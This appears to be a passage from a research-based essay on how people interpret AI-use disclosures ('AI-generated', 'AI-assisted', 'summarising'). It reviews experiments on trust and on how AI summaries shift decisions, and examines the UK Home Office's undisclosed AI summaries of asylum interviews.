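People who got no definition of the label rated the labelled headlines 0.10 points lower than the control group did, on 6-point scales for accuracy and willingness to share. People who read that AI had done everything rated them 0.08 points lower. The two milder definitions had no detectable effect. Readers without a definition reacted much like readers who had been told that AI did the whole job.

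The researchers also asked people directly what the label means, since two groups can give similar ratings for different reasons. On a 7-point scale, people who had read no definition agreed most that AI wrote the whole article (5.11), but their agreement with lesser uses, such as writing a first draft or condensing an article into a headline, averaged 4.77. They tended to disagree that AI had chosen the topic (3.29). Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation without human supervision, which goes somewhat further than these answers support. Many readers may think that the label covers any substantial use of AI.

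Anyone who assumed full automation would have been wrong about these headlines, because ChatGPT wrote a headline and a one-sentence introduction from the text of an existing article.

People seem to know roughly what "AI generated" means. Ziv Epstein, David Rand and colleagues gave more than 5,100 people in five countries one of nine terms and asked whether it applied to each of 20 types of content, according to MIT Sloan. People associated "AI generated" most closely with content made using AI. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it, according to MIT Media Lab's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* The study compared people's answers with a description of the content, which few others do. But it tested whether people could recognise the category, and someone can correctly recognise an article as AI-generated without knowing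 how much of it a journalist wrote or checked.

Readers also draw conclusions about truth from a label that describes only how something was made. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, a label saying the image was AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. On average, participants said that every label in the study, including this one, helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. The inference was helpful here because all the images were misleading. Participants also rated the AI labels as better than the "false" or "misleading" labels at explaining how the image was made, but the study did not test whether they understood how it was made.

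### "AI-assisted" and "minor tasks"

Institutions rarely say that AI generated a decision. They more often say that AI assists their staff, which gives readers a different picture. In *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans each rated the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People had written all the comments with AI help, but participants saw them labelled as the work of a human, an AI, a "human with AI assistance" or an "AI with human assistance", or saw no label.

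When the researchers asked how the comments had been produced, participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas polished by AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas refined by humans. This analysis was exploratory, but the ratings were consistent with these interpretations. On a 5-point scale, comments containing fallacies scored 3.37 under "human with AI assistance" and 3.35 under "human", but 2.59 under "AI with human assistance", 2.53 under "AI" and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments got similar scores under every label.

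The label "human with AI assistance" was accurate, but people who saw it were much more forgiving of bad arguments than people who saw no label. That group and the group who saw the label "human" also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues interpret as a sign that they thought less carefully.

An employer that has software score resumes and a recruiter look at the scores has the same choice of word order. It could write "Our recruiters, assisted by AI, review every application" or "AI reviews every application, with recruiter oversight." If applicants read these phrases as Nahar's participants did, they will infer from the first that the recruiter did the judging and from the second that the software did.

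Readers also misread phrases that rank tasks by size, such as "minor" or "major" tasks. The most direct evidence of misreading comes from freelance work, where researchers could compare what readers understood with what the writers meant. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 145 clients of freelance platforms and collected the policies that some of them had set on workers' use of AI. They sorted the policies into five groups ranging from no AI use to AI for everything, with AI for minor tasks and AI for major tasks in between. Then 100 freelancers each read one policy from each group and judged what it allowed.

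Workers overestimated how much AI use the restrictive policies permitted and underestimated how much the permissive ones did. They overestimated by about three-quarters of a standard deviation for "minor tasks" policies, and underestimated by more than that for policies under which the work was meant to be fully automated. But when workers judged whether particular uses were acceptable, they made the most mistakes under the two middle groups, "minor tasks" and "major tasks". For "major tasks" policies, there was no significant gap in the overall amount of AI use that workers thought was permitted, presumably because some allowed too much and others too little.

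Workers and clients disagreed about which tasks are minor. Workers considered drafting emails minor, while clients considered emails to customers major. All the clients considered generating ideas major, but many workers called it minor if AI only helped with early brainstorming. Some policies told workers to use "common sense" or to avoid AI for "making final decisions", without explaining which decisions counted.

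Both sides agreed that summarising, proofreading and grammar checks are minor uses of AI. When an employer writes "AI summarises applications", the employer and the applicant may therefore picture the same small task. But their agreement doesn't show that summaries have little influence on who gets an interview.

These policies gave workers permission to use AI, whereas a hiring notice describes how someone else uses it, but a notice can leave out similar detail. Barnwood Trust's label "administrative tasks" suggests how big the tasks are without saying what they involve. Freelancers may be better than applicants at filling in the missing detail, because those who had already worked under explicit AI policies interpreted new ones more accurately. An applicant who misreads a notice seldom finds out, so she has little chance to learn.

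### Effort and checking

People also infer how hard someone worked. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 Americans each read one of two very short stories, both written by Anthropic's model Claude. Some were told that the author was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some that it was Claude, and some were not given an author. The typical estimate (geometric mean) of the time the author had spent on the story was 148 minutes for J. Taylor, 75 minutes for the unnamed author and 6 minutes for Claude.

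Readers' ratings of the story barely differed. On a 7-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the story averaged 4.72 when credited to J. Taylor, 4.37 with no author named and 4.52 when credited to Claude. These differences could easily be chance, though the study was too small to rule out modestly lower ratings for AI. The label made people's beliefs about the writing process much more accurate but hardly changed their ratings, so if the experiment had measured only ratings, the disclosure would have seemed to do almost nothing.

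Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, varied the amount of AI help. They recruited 261 people in Japan. Each person read four texts, such as a thank-you letter, a news report or a passage from a novel, and rated the author's character and ability. Participants then learned that AI had "generated or edited" a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and saw the affected sentences highlighted. They rated the author again and explained any change. The analysis covers 990 of these before-and-after ratings.

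The higher the stated percentage of AI use, the lower people rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the less they wanted to deal with the author again. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability fell most for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. People who reported knowing more about AI were more tolerant. The same loss of trust discourages researchers from disclosing AI use.

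In their explanations, readers inferred far more than the single number they were given. Of 929 comments, 144 doubted the author's credibility or expertise and 103 complained about a lack of effort, mostly when the stated share was at least half. One participant, told 80%, wrote that it was unclear whether the author had verified the information. Another, told 70%, felt sure that the author had barely proofread the AI's sentences. The disclosure did not cover checking or proofreading.

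Low percentages led people to infer a more favorable role for AI. The largest group of comments, 183, described AI's role as appropriate or helpful, and about two-thirds of these came from people told that its share was below half. One person who read "10%" on a guide to industrial equipment imagined that AI had found and filled the gaps in a human draft.

All of these stories were wrong, because GPT-4o had written every text, apart from minor corrections to the Japanese. The researchers misinformed participants to vary the stated percentage while keeping the texts the same. The study therefore can't show whether people understand an honest figure. It does suggest that people still invent the rest of the process when given an exact-looking number.

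People may also treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports this effect for hypothetical messages of apology and blame. An applicant who learns that AI helped write a kind rejection email might reasonably take the kindness less seriously.

### Trust can change without better judgement

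Several large experiments measure how people respond to labelled content but not what they infer from the label. Of these, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the strongest sample, 3,861 British adults drawn at random from the population. Participants read an article about universal basic income, and half of them saw a note that ChatGPT had generated it. None were asked what they thought ChatGPT had done. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it. The effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

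People can also believe a label saying that AI wrote a message and be persuaded by the message just as much. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested messages about public policies on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, and most participants believed the label, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*.

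Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes how ten newsrooms in the US, Brazil and Switzerland added disclosures to stories they had produced with AI help. Of the readers who answered a survey linked from the disclosure, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said it made them more likely to. Respondents were self-selected, and 80% had at least a bachelor's degree.

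Two controlled experiments with broader American samples found milder effects. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents reduced trust in the news organisation by a small but statistically significant amount. The declines for drafting and summarising were not significant, and disclosing translation made almost no difference. If trust depended mainly on how much AI contributed, disclosing that it drafted a story would probably reduce trust more than disclosing that it transcribed an interview. The differences between tasks may be noise, and the test of summaries and translations also showed participants familiar news brands, so the results don't reliably rank the tasks. But an institution can't safely infer from a small drop in trust that readers think the AI played a small part.

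An AI label can make people worse at telling true from false. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, an experiment published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang (2026) had 433 people in China rate eight social media posts about health, four true and four false. GPT-4 wrote all eight, and some, chosen at random, carried a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

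On a 5-point scale, the warning lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.71. Without the warning, true posts scored a little over 0.8 points higher than false ones. With it, false posts scored 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning was correct on every post where it appeared, so a reader who believed it would have had a more accurate idea of where the post came from. But readers on average became less able to judge whether a post was true.

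The rise for false posts is less certain. It rests on a few posts about two health topics, and it conflicts with Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that labels lowered belief in false claims. Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, but they did not measure this. The fall for true posts has more support. Altay and Gilardi found a similar fall for true and false headlines, including human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but also made people doubt true claims with labelled AI images and accept false claims with human-made ones.

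### What people infer from no disclosure

Readers who see no label seem to assume that a person did most of the work. In the short story experiment, readers estimated 75 minutes for an unnamed author, about half the estimate for J. Taylor but about 12 times the estimate for Claude. In Altay and Gilardi's studies, though, labelling some headlines did not make people trust the unlabelled ones more.

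Many people also fail to notice disclosures. In the Trusting News experiments, more than 80% of participants noticed a label at the bottom or side of an article, but only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over it. For translations the figure was 26%. Todasco and Cesare placed the author's name directly above a 200-word story, and 14% of their original 300 participants still could not correctly identify it afterwards.

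Writers and readers disagree about when AI use needs to be disclosed. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 Americans a short description of someone writing with AI help. They asked participants to imagine being either the reader or the writer and to answer yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The study did not measure trust or beliefs about the AI's role in a real text.

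In the baseline situation, where the writer let the AI take the lead, writers had about 80% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. If 80 out of 100 readers thought disclosure necessary, only about 45 out of 100 writers would. When the writer closely steered the AI towards a goal, readers saw less need for disclosure and writers slightly more, so the estimated gap almost vanished. Both groups considered disclosure more necessary when the writer used the AI's text with few changes or could not have produced similar work alone. The writer's effort made no significant difference.

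Because of this gap, a reader who believes that a writer would have to mention letting AI take the lead may conclude from the lack of a disclosure that this didn't happen, when the writer merely thought it not worth mentioning. Hwang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in freelancing, where 26% of clients expected workers to volunteer that they had used AI, while 9% of workers said they would. Most workers also believed that clients could usually tell from the work itself, but clients were much less confident about that.

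### Do the findings apply to applicants and claimants?

| Study | Beliefs about the AI's part | Trust or acceptance | Did researchers compare the beliefs with the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | what "AI-generated" means | accuracy, willingness to share | no |
| Epstein and colleagues, in MIT Sloan | which content a term covers | none | yes, with descriptions of the content |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | how well people felt they understood | belief in the claim | no |
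| Nahar and colleagues | how people thought the comments came about | logic, trust in the commenter | no |
| Hwang and colleagues | which uses a policy allows | none | yes, with what clients meant |
| Todasco and Cesare | minutes of work | opinion of the story | no |
| Nakano and colleagues | only in written comments | impression of the author | no, the percentages were invented |
| Wang and colleagues | none | accuracy, support for the policy | no |
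| Gallegos and colleagues | whether people believed the label | change of opinion | no |
| Trusting News | whether people noticed the label | trust | no |
| Lin and Zhang | none | credibility of true and false posts | no |
| Fang and colleagues | none | none, only whether disclosure is necessary | no |

None of these studies compared what people believed after reading a notice about a decision in their own case with what the system had done. The freelance study comes closest, but its readers were deciding how to do a job. For applicants and claimants, we have to extrapolate from studies of other groups.

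The findings about wording probably carry over best, because they depend on how people understand ordinary phrases. "With AI assistance" probably suggests a human in charge to someone reading a hiring notice, just as it does to someone reading a news comment. But job applicants may often underestimate the AI's part, whereas readers in Altay and Gilardi's experiments overestimated it. News labels tend to use the strongest word, "generated", while hiring notices tend to use milder words, such as "assist" or "summarise", and often add that a human decides. This is a prediction from the evidence on wording and should be tested.

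The sizes of the trust effects carry over much less well. A reader who distrusts an article can look for another one, while a claimant who distrusts a benefits office still has to deal with it. Readers can also judge the quality of the text for themselves, whatever the label. Job applicants never see the summary the recruiter read, so they depend more on the notice.

Lin and Zhang offer a little evidence that having more at stake does not make people harder to mislead. People who considered a health topic important to them reacted to the warning much like everyone else, except that on one of the two topics, greater involvement went with a larger rise in the credibility of false posts. But interest in a health topic is a weak stand-in for needing a job or asylum.

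The experiments put a label next to a short text and asked questions within minutes, whereas an employer may put its notice in a privacy policy that applicants never open. Several samples were also unusually well educated or consisted of people who regularly take online surveys. Knowledge of AI made readers more tolerant in Nakano's study, so people who know less about it might react more strongly.

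Readers in 2026 may also have a better idea of what "AI-generated" covers than participants in the earlier experiments did. Altay and Gilardi, Wittenberg, Wang, and Lin and Zhang did their fieldwork in 2023 and 2024, and 53% of the people Wang and colleagues asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure.

An employer could find out at little expense what its applicants understand. After they read the notice, it could ask them whether software ranked the applications and whether a recruiter read each resume in full, then compare their answers with its actual process.

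## Does the word "summarising" understate AI's influence on an outcome?

"Summarising" often understates AI's influence, mainly when the decision-maker reads the summary instead of the original. In several experiments, people's opinions moved towards the AI summary they had just read. The largest shifts came from summaries that researchers had deliberately slanted or had chosen because they misrepresented the original. When law students had an accurate one-sentence summary next to the full document, researchers detected no effect on their judgements.

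### How a summary can change a decision

Suppose a woman claiming a disability benefit describes her daily life in a four-page statement. On the first page she writes that she can walk to the shop. On the third she adds that she then has to lie down for the rest of the afternoon, and that about three days a week she can't get dressed without help. The benefits office gives its caseworker a one-paragraph AI summary of the statement.

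The LLM has to choose what to include, so it may keep the walk to the shop and leave out the afternoon in bed. It may put the walk first and the dressing last, and reword "about three days a week" as "sometimes". Every sentence of the summary would still be true, but the caseworker would picture a healthier claimant. The LLM may also invent something, for example that the woman lives with her daughter, who only visits. A caseworker who checks each sentence of the summary against the statement will catch the invention but not the omission, because nothing in the summary points to what was left out.

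LLMs seem to favour the start of a text when they summarise it. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, split texts into thirds and measured how closely an LLM's summary resembled each third. About 10% of summaries resembled the first third noticeably more than the second. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since writers often put their main points first, but a claimant who doesn't mention their most serious problem until page three could lose out. Summaries can also understate disagreement. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, cite an experiment in which AI summaries led readers to see polarised online discussions as balanced.

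The caseworker could correct all of this by reading the four pages, if she has time. Many files are far longer. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, notes that care records often span decades, so practitioners can't realistically read everything, and that people have come to avoidable harm because workers didn't know what was in their records. A summary can therefore bring up a fact that the caseworker would never have reached, but it can also discourage her from reading the file. Wang, Goyal and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research in which web users who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it. Unlike a web user, a caseworker has a duty to look further, but she also has other claims waiting.

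### Summaries that misrepresent the original

Alessa and colleagues had six LLMs summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases on average, ranging from 14.5% for one of Meta's Llama models on reviews to 45.9% for a small Qwen model on interviews. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may do better.

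Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. According to Alessa and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' own star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of the originals and, independently, 8% of the summaries, about 15% of summaries would seem to change the tone even if none did. The true figure is probably lower, because a star rating doesn't always match the text and the model may make the same mistake about a review and its summary. Still, the lowest rates in the study are close to what labelling errors alone could produce.

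To see whether a change of tone affects decisions, the researchers showed 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or LLM summaries of those reviews. People said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% of the time after reading an original. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, so people said they would buy about 62% more often after reading a summary. The price they were willing to pay rose by only 4.5%.

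According to UC San Diego's account of the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers picked these reviews because the summaries changed their framing in extreme ways. In each case, the LLM had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for four of the models. Only about 4% of their Amazon summaries made a neutral or negative review positive. More often, the models turned positive reviews into neutral summaries.

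The buying test therefore measured the effect of summaries that are wrong in a flattering way, not the average effect of summaries. If 4% of summaries contain such an error and each one raises purchases by 32 points, the average rise is just over one point, and errors in the other direction could cancel it. The average matters less to an affected person, because a claimant whose summary is one of the rare bad ones may lose her benefit even if summaries make almost no difference to the total number of awards.

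Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a much larger test and registered their main hypotheses in advance. They showed 2,004 people mock search results about four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. People's attitudes moved towards whichever side the summary took, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

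Even a quarter of a standard deviation can matter a lot in a selective process. Suppose an employer interviews applicants whose ratings fall in the top 5% of a bell curve. If the summaries raised the ratings of one group of otherwise typical applicants by that much, about 8% of the group would get an interview, compared with about 3% if the summaries lowered their ratings by the same amount. Summaries might affect recruiters' ratings more or less than they affect attitudes to health topics. Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits had less effect on people who already knew the topic well. An experienced recruiter knows the job well but knows nothing about the applicant until she reads the summary or the resume.

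### People underestimate what the summary did

Wang, Goyal and colleagues could compare a summary's influence on people with people's own view of that influence. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. After each of the three, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it on 5-point scales.

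The summaries were slanted. The researchers made opposite versions of Amazon's real AI summaries by reversing the judgements by hand, for example changing a camera's autofocus from fast to slow. They acknowledge that real summaries tend to be more measured.

On average, a summary moved people's opinion of the product 0.64 points in the summary's direction. In the researchers' statistical model, the shift was about 0.89 points when people read the summary before the reviews and 0.39 when they read it afterwards. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. When the summary came first, a negative one moved opinions by about 1.5 points and a positive one by 0.3, perhaps because the seller's description had already made people like the product.

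The researchers had predicted that people would side with the summary when it conflicted with the reviews, but people sided with the reviews. The reviews also influenced people about as much whether they came first or second, so reading the original can undo a first impression from the summary. But the survey showed everyone the reviews, whereas a recruiter has to decide to open the application.

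After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but the summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27% to 28%. They had some insight, since their rankings matched the more influential source about two-thirds of the time. But they wrongly ranked the reviews above the summary at least five times as often as they made the reverse mistake. They weren't naive about AI either, and one wrote, "I listen to people over AI."

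The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it has a weakness, because being helpful is not quite the same as being influential. Suppose a shopper's rating rises from 3 to 4 after she reads a positive summary and stays at 4 after she reads positive reviews. The measure would attribute the whole change to the summary, but the shopper could reasonably say the reviews helped more because they convinced her that the 4 was right.

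Even if this difference explains part of the gap, an institution can't find out how much its summaries matter just by asking the people who use them. A recruiter who says she glances at the summary but relies on the application may be sincere and mistaken. If an employer bases its notice on what recruiters say rather than on a comparison of their choices with and without summaries, the notice will probably understate the AI's influence.

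### Ordinary summaries of resumes and care records

Two studies used summaries that nobody had slanted or picked for their errors. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 525 resumes and varied the applicant's apparent race or gender by changing the first name and, in some versions, adding activities and awards that hinted at the applicant's background. Six LLMs summarised the versions, and software scored the summaries on five measures, including how positive they were and how long they took to read. The researchers had checked with human resources staff that these measures reflected differences that mattered to the staff.

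They then tested, for each model and style of summary, whether scores differed between groups. For race, up to 20% of these tests found a difference. For gender, the share was at most 3%, and close to zero for every model. Summaries from Cohere's Command-R showed no racial differences, while those from Mixtral 8x7B showed them in about 17% of tests.

The 20% is a share of statistical tests, so it doesn't mean that one applicant in five got a different summary because of race. A test can also detect a consistent difference that is too small for a recruiter to notice. Where the researchers changed the activities as well as the name, even accurate summaries might differ. No recruiter used these summaries to choose candidates, so the study can't show whether the differences would keep people from getting interviews.

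Rickman's study used real files on the needs of 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority. An LLM rewrote each file with only the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarised both versions at several lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences between men and women. Those by Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Care services are allocated by need, so a social worker who relied on Gemma's summaries might offer women less help, though Rickman did not test this.

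Two councils could therefore both truthfully state that AI summarises case notes, even if only one uses a tool that plays down women's needs. A council could also switch from one model to the other without changing its notice. The instructions matter as well as the model. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), two LLMs summarised Swiss court cases with no assigned role, as a judge, or as a lawyer for one side. Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases and judged whether each favoured the defence or, in private disputes, the plaintiff. An employer could similarly check its instructions by asking staff whether the summaries favour or count against applicants.

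### A null result with law students

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that summaries can be harmless. In the study, 206 students at nine US law schools read three legal complaints, the documents in which a plaintiff sets out a case. Some students also got a one-sentence AI summary, some got AI highlighting of important words, some got both, and some got neither. They then answered factual questions about each complaint and rated whether the plaintiff should win.

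The summaries had no detectable effect on how the students rated the plaintiff's case, how accurately they answered questions, or whether they read to the end. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. One summary even stated the plaintiff's allegation as fact: "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race". The students presumably knew that a complaint contains only one side's claims.

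The conditions were unusually favourable, however. The researchers used only summaries that two lawyers both judged fit to publish, and 58 out of 100 met that standard. The full complaint stayed on the screen, and the students had to look at it because the factual questions covered details that a one-sentence summary could not contain. The study could also have missed an effect on ratings as small as the one Xu and colleagues found. It took place in 2022, with a model that wrote far shorter summaries than an LLM typically writes for a recruiter today.

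| Study | Summaries | What readers had | Effect on judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alessa and colleagues | ordinary output, picked for flattering errors | the summary or the original | would buy in 84% of cases, against 52% |
| Xu and colleagues | one-sided by design | search results, with or without a summary | attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation |
| Wang, Goyal and colleagues | real summaries and hand-reversed versions | the summary and some of the reviews | opinions moved 0.64 points on a 5-point scale |
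| Nielsen and colleagues | ordinary output, picked for quality | the full document, with or without a summary | none detected |
| Seshadri and colleagues | ordinary output | no decision-makers took part | not measured |
| Rickman | ordinary output | no decision-makers took part | not measured |

None of these studies compared a professional's decision based on an ordinary AI summary with another professional's decision on the same case based on the full file. That comparison matters most to an applicant or claimant.

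Such a test is feasible because medical researchers already use similar designs. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered questions about patients' charts, sometimes with an LLM summary beside the record and sometimes with the record alone. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 trauma care providers made decisions about timed emergency cases with no AI, with AI that drew the information together, and with AI that also recommended a treatment. A benefits office could use the same three conditions to separate the influence of a summary from that of a recommendation.

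### Should the comparison be with a human summary?

A defender of AI summaries can reply that officials have always relied on summaries, and that the clerks who wrote them also selected and slanted. A peer reviewer made this objection to Alessa and colleagues, arguing that without human summaries to compare, nobody knows whether LLMs change the tone more than people do, and that some changes of emphasis may be reasonable editorial judgement. The researchers conceded that their study could not settle whether LLMs are better or worse than people. They defended their standard partly by arguing that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The academic who weighed up the reviews disagreed, because if that were true there would be no point in summarising.

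The reply is right that leaving things out is not a fault in itself. LLMs also do well when experts rate the quality of summaries. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports the result in its title for summaries of a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation. Rickman cites research in which LLMs summarised health records better than people did.

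But rating a summary is different from deciding a case with it. The knee rehabilitation study leaves the quality of decisions to future research. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians compare summaries of 99 cases without knowing whether a doctor or an LLM had written them. For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, three clinicians did the same with summaries of 70 simulated patient records. A judge writing in Judicature, a journal for the legal profession, timed law clerks and interns as they summarised trial testimony and compared their work with that of an AI tool. These comparisons assess how good the summaries are or how quickly people can produce them, but they can't show whether the physicians would have treated a patient differently, or the judge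 ruled differently, after reading the other summary.

The right comparison also depends on what the AI replaced. If clerks used to summarise the files, AI's influence is the difference between decisions based on their summaries and decisions based on the AI's. If officials used to read the whole file, the comparison should be with decisions based on the whole file, and the institution can't defend its AI summaries by comparing them with human summaries that nobody would have written. An applicant can't tell from "AI summarises applications" which of these changes took place.

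Even when a human summary is the right baseline, an LLM's errors may follow a different pattern from clerks' errors. Clerks' habits differ, so a claimant who gets an unsympathetic clerk this year may get a kinder one next time. The same LLM may play down the same kind of need in every file, in every office that uses it. But researchers can test an LLM for bias much more easily than they can test a clerk. Rickman gave models the same file twice, once about Mr Smith and once about Mrs Smith. A clerk who received both would notice, and might write the second summary to match the first.

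### When is "summarising" a fair description?

An employer that writes "AI summarises applications" describes its AI use fairly if its recruiters also read every application in full before choosing, preferably before they see the summary. The summary then serves mostly as a reminder, and recruiters can notice what it left out. The description is also fair if the summary is only kept as a record and plays no part in the decision.

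The word "summarising" misleads when recruiters read only the summaries at the stage where most applicants are eliminated, because the LLM then determines what the recruiter knows about each applicant, which few people would call a clerical task. It also misleads if the employer tells the LLM to assess applicants, for example by listing their strengths and weaknesses for the job. The EU's exemption for neutral summaries of asylum interviews rules out this kind of addition.

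The question is harder to answer when files are very long. A social worker with twenty years of case notes would not have read them all anyway, and without a summary might have relied on the latest few entries. An AI summary could greatly influence her decision and improve it. "Summarising" would still understate that influence, although the person receiving care might welcome it. That person would probably most want to know what the summaries tend to miss, and whether they can read and correct their own summary before the social worker decides.

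## What were asylum applicants told when the UK Home Office summarised their interviews with AI?

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, did not tell asylum applicants that AI was summarising their interviews, either during its 2024 pilots or after all asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. It published an evaluation that includes an error rate, which is more than any employer in the ICO's recruitment review gave its candidates. But applicants would have to look for the evaluation themselves, and nothing in their cases would prompt them to.

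### The tools and the pilots

An asylum applicant sets out her claim in an interview whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker who decides the claim may not have interviewed her. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses an LLM to condense the transcript into a short document for the caseworker. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Caseworkers need both kinds of information to decide what the applicant fears and whether the fear is well founded.

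The Home Office ran its pilots between May and December 2024 and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In each pilot, some caseworkers used the AI tool and a smaller group did not.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
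| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |
| Doubted its accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

The survey percentages come from very few people. If the 23% is a share of the 26 survey replies, it represents six caseworkers. Most respondents (77%) said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. Some caseworkers complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

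Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and withdrew the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information. The pilot results therefore describe only summaries that had passed a check, as in the experiment with law students. The Home Office didn't publish how many of the withdrawn summaries invented something and how many left something out.

### Did the Home Office compare decisions with and without the tool?

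The two groups decided different cases, and the comparison was too small to reveal much. Reviewers assessed a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar share passed. They attributed none of the failures to the tool. The Home Office does not give the sample size or the pass rates.

"Similar quality" was also a low standard at the time. According to *Regular procedure*, an account of the British asylum process, 52% of the decisions the Home Office checked internally in 2024 met its own standards. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025.

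A summary could also change who gets asylum without making decisions look worse to reviewers. The Home Office reports no significant difference in outcomes between the groups for the most common nationality, and concedes that the pilot was too small to test every characteristic. It was also too small to reliably detect a modest difference in outcomes overall. If about half of all claims succeeded, then with 334 cases in one group and 95 in the other, the success rates would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the tool had caused one in twenty applicants to be refused asylum they would otherwise have received, the pilot would probably not have detected it.

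The Home Office also interviewed 11 caseworkers, and none thought a summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. They may be right, but they had no way to know what they would have decided without it. Shoppers in one experiment often misjudged how much an AI summary had influenced them. The Home Office could test this by giving the same transcripts to some caseworkers with summaries and to others without.

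### What applicants could find out

In a freedom of information response quoted in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, the Home Office said it had not told interviewees about the AI tool during the pilot and would not tell applicants after the rollout. Its reasons were that the tool was "an additional aide" and that caseworkers still had to review the full transcript. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions. In October 2026, its *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that applicants were still not being told.

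An applicant can get the transcript and recording of her interview and correct the record. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that she can't see the summary. If the transcript says "cousin" where she said "brother", she or her lawyer can have it corrected, but if the summary leaves out the brother, neither of them will know. If the Home Office refuses her claim and the refusal letter never mentions him, she might suspect an omission, but she couldn't tell whether the caseworker had read about the brother and thought him unimportant or had relied on a summary without him.

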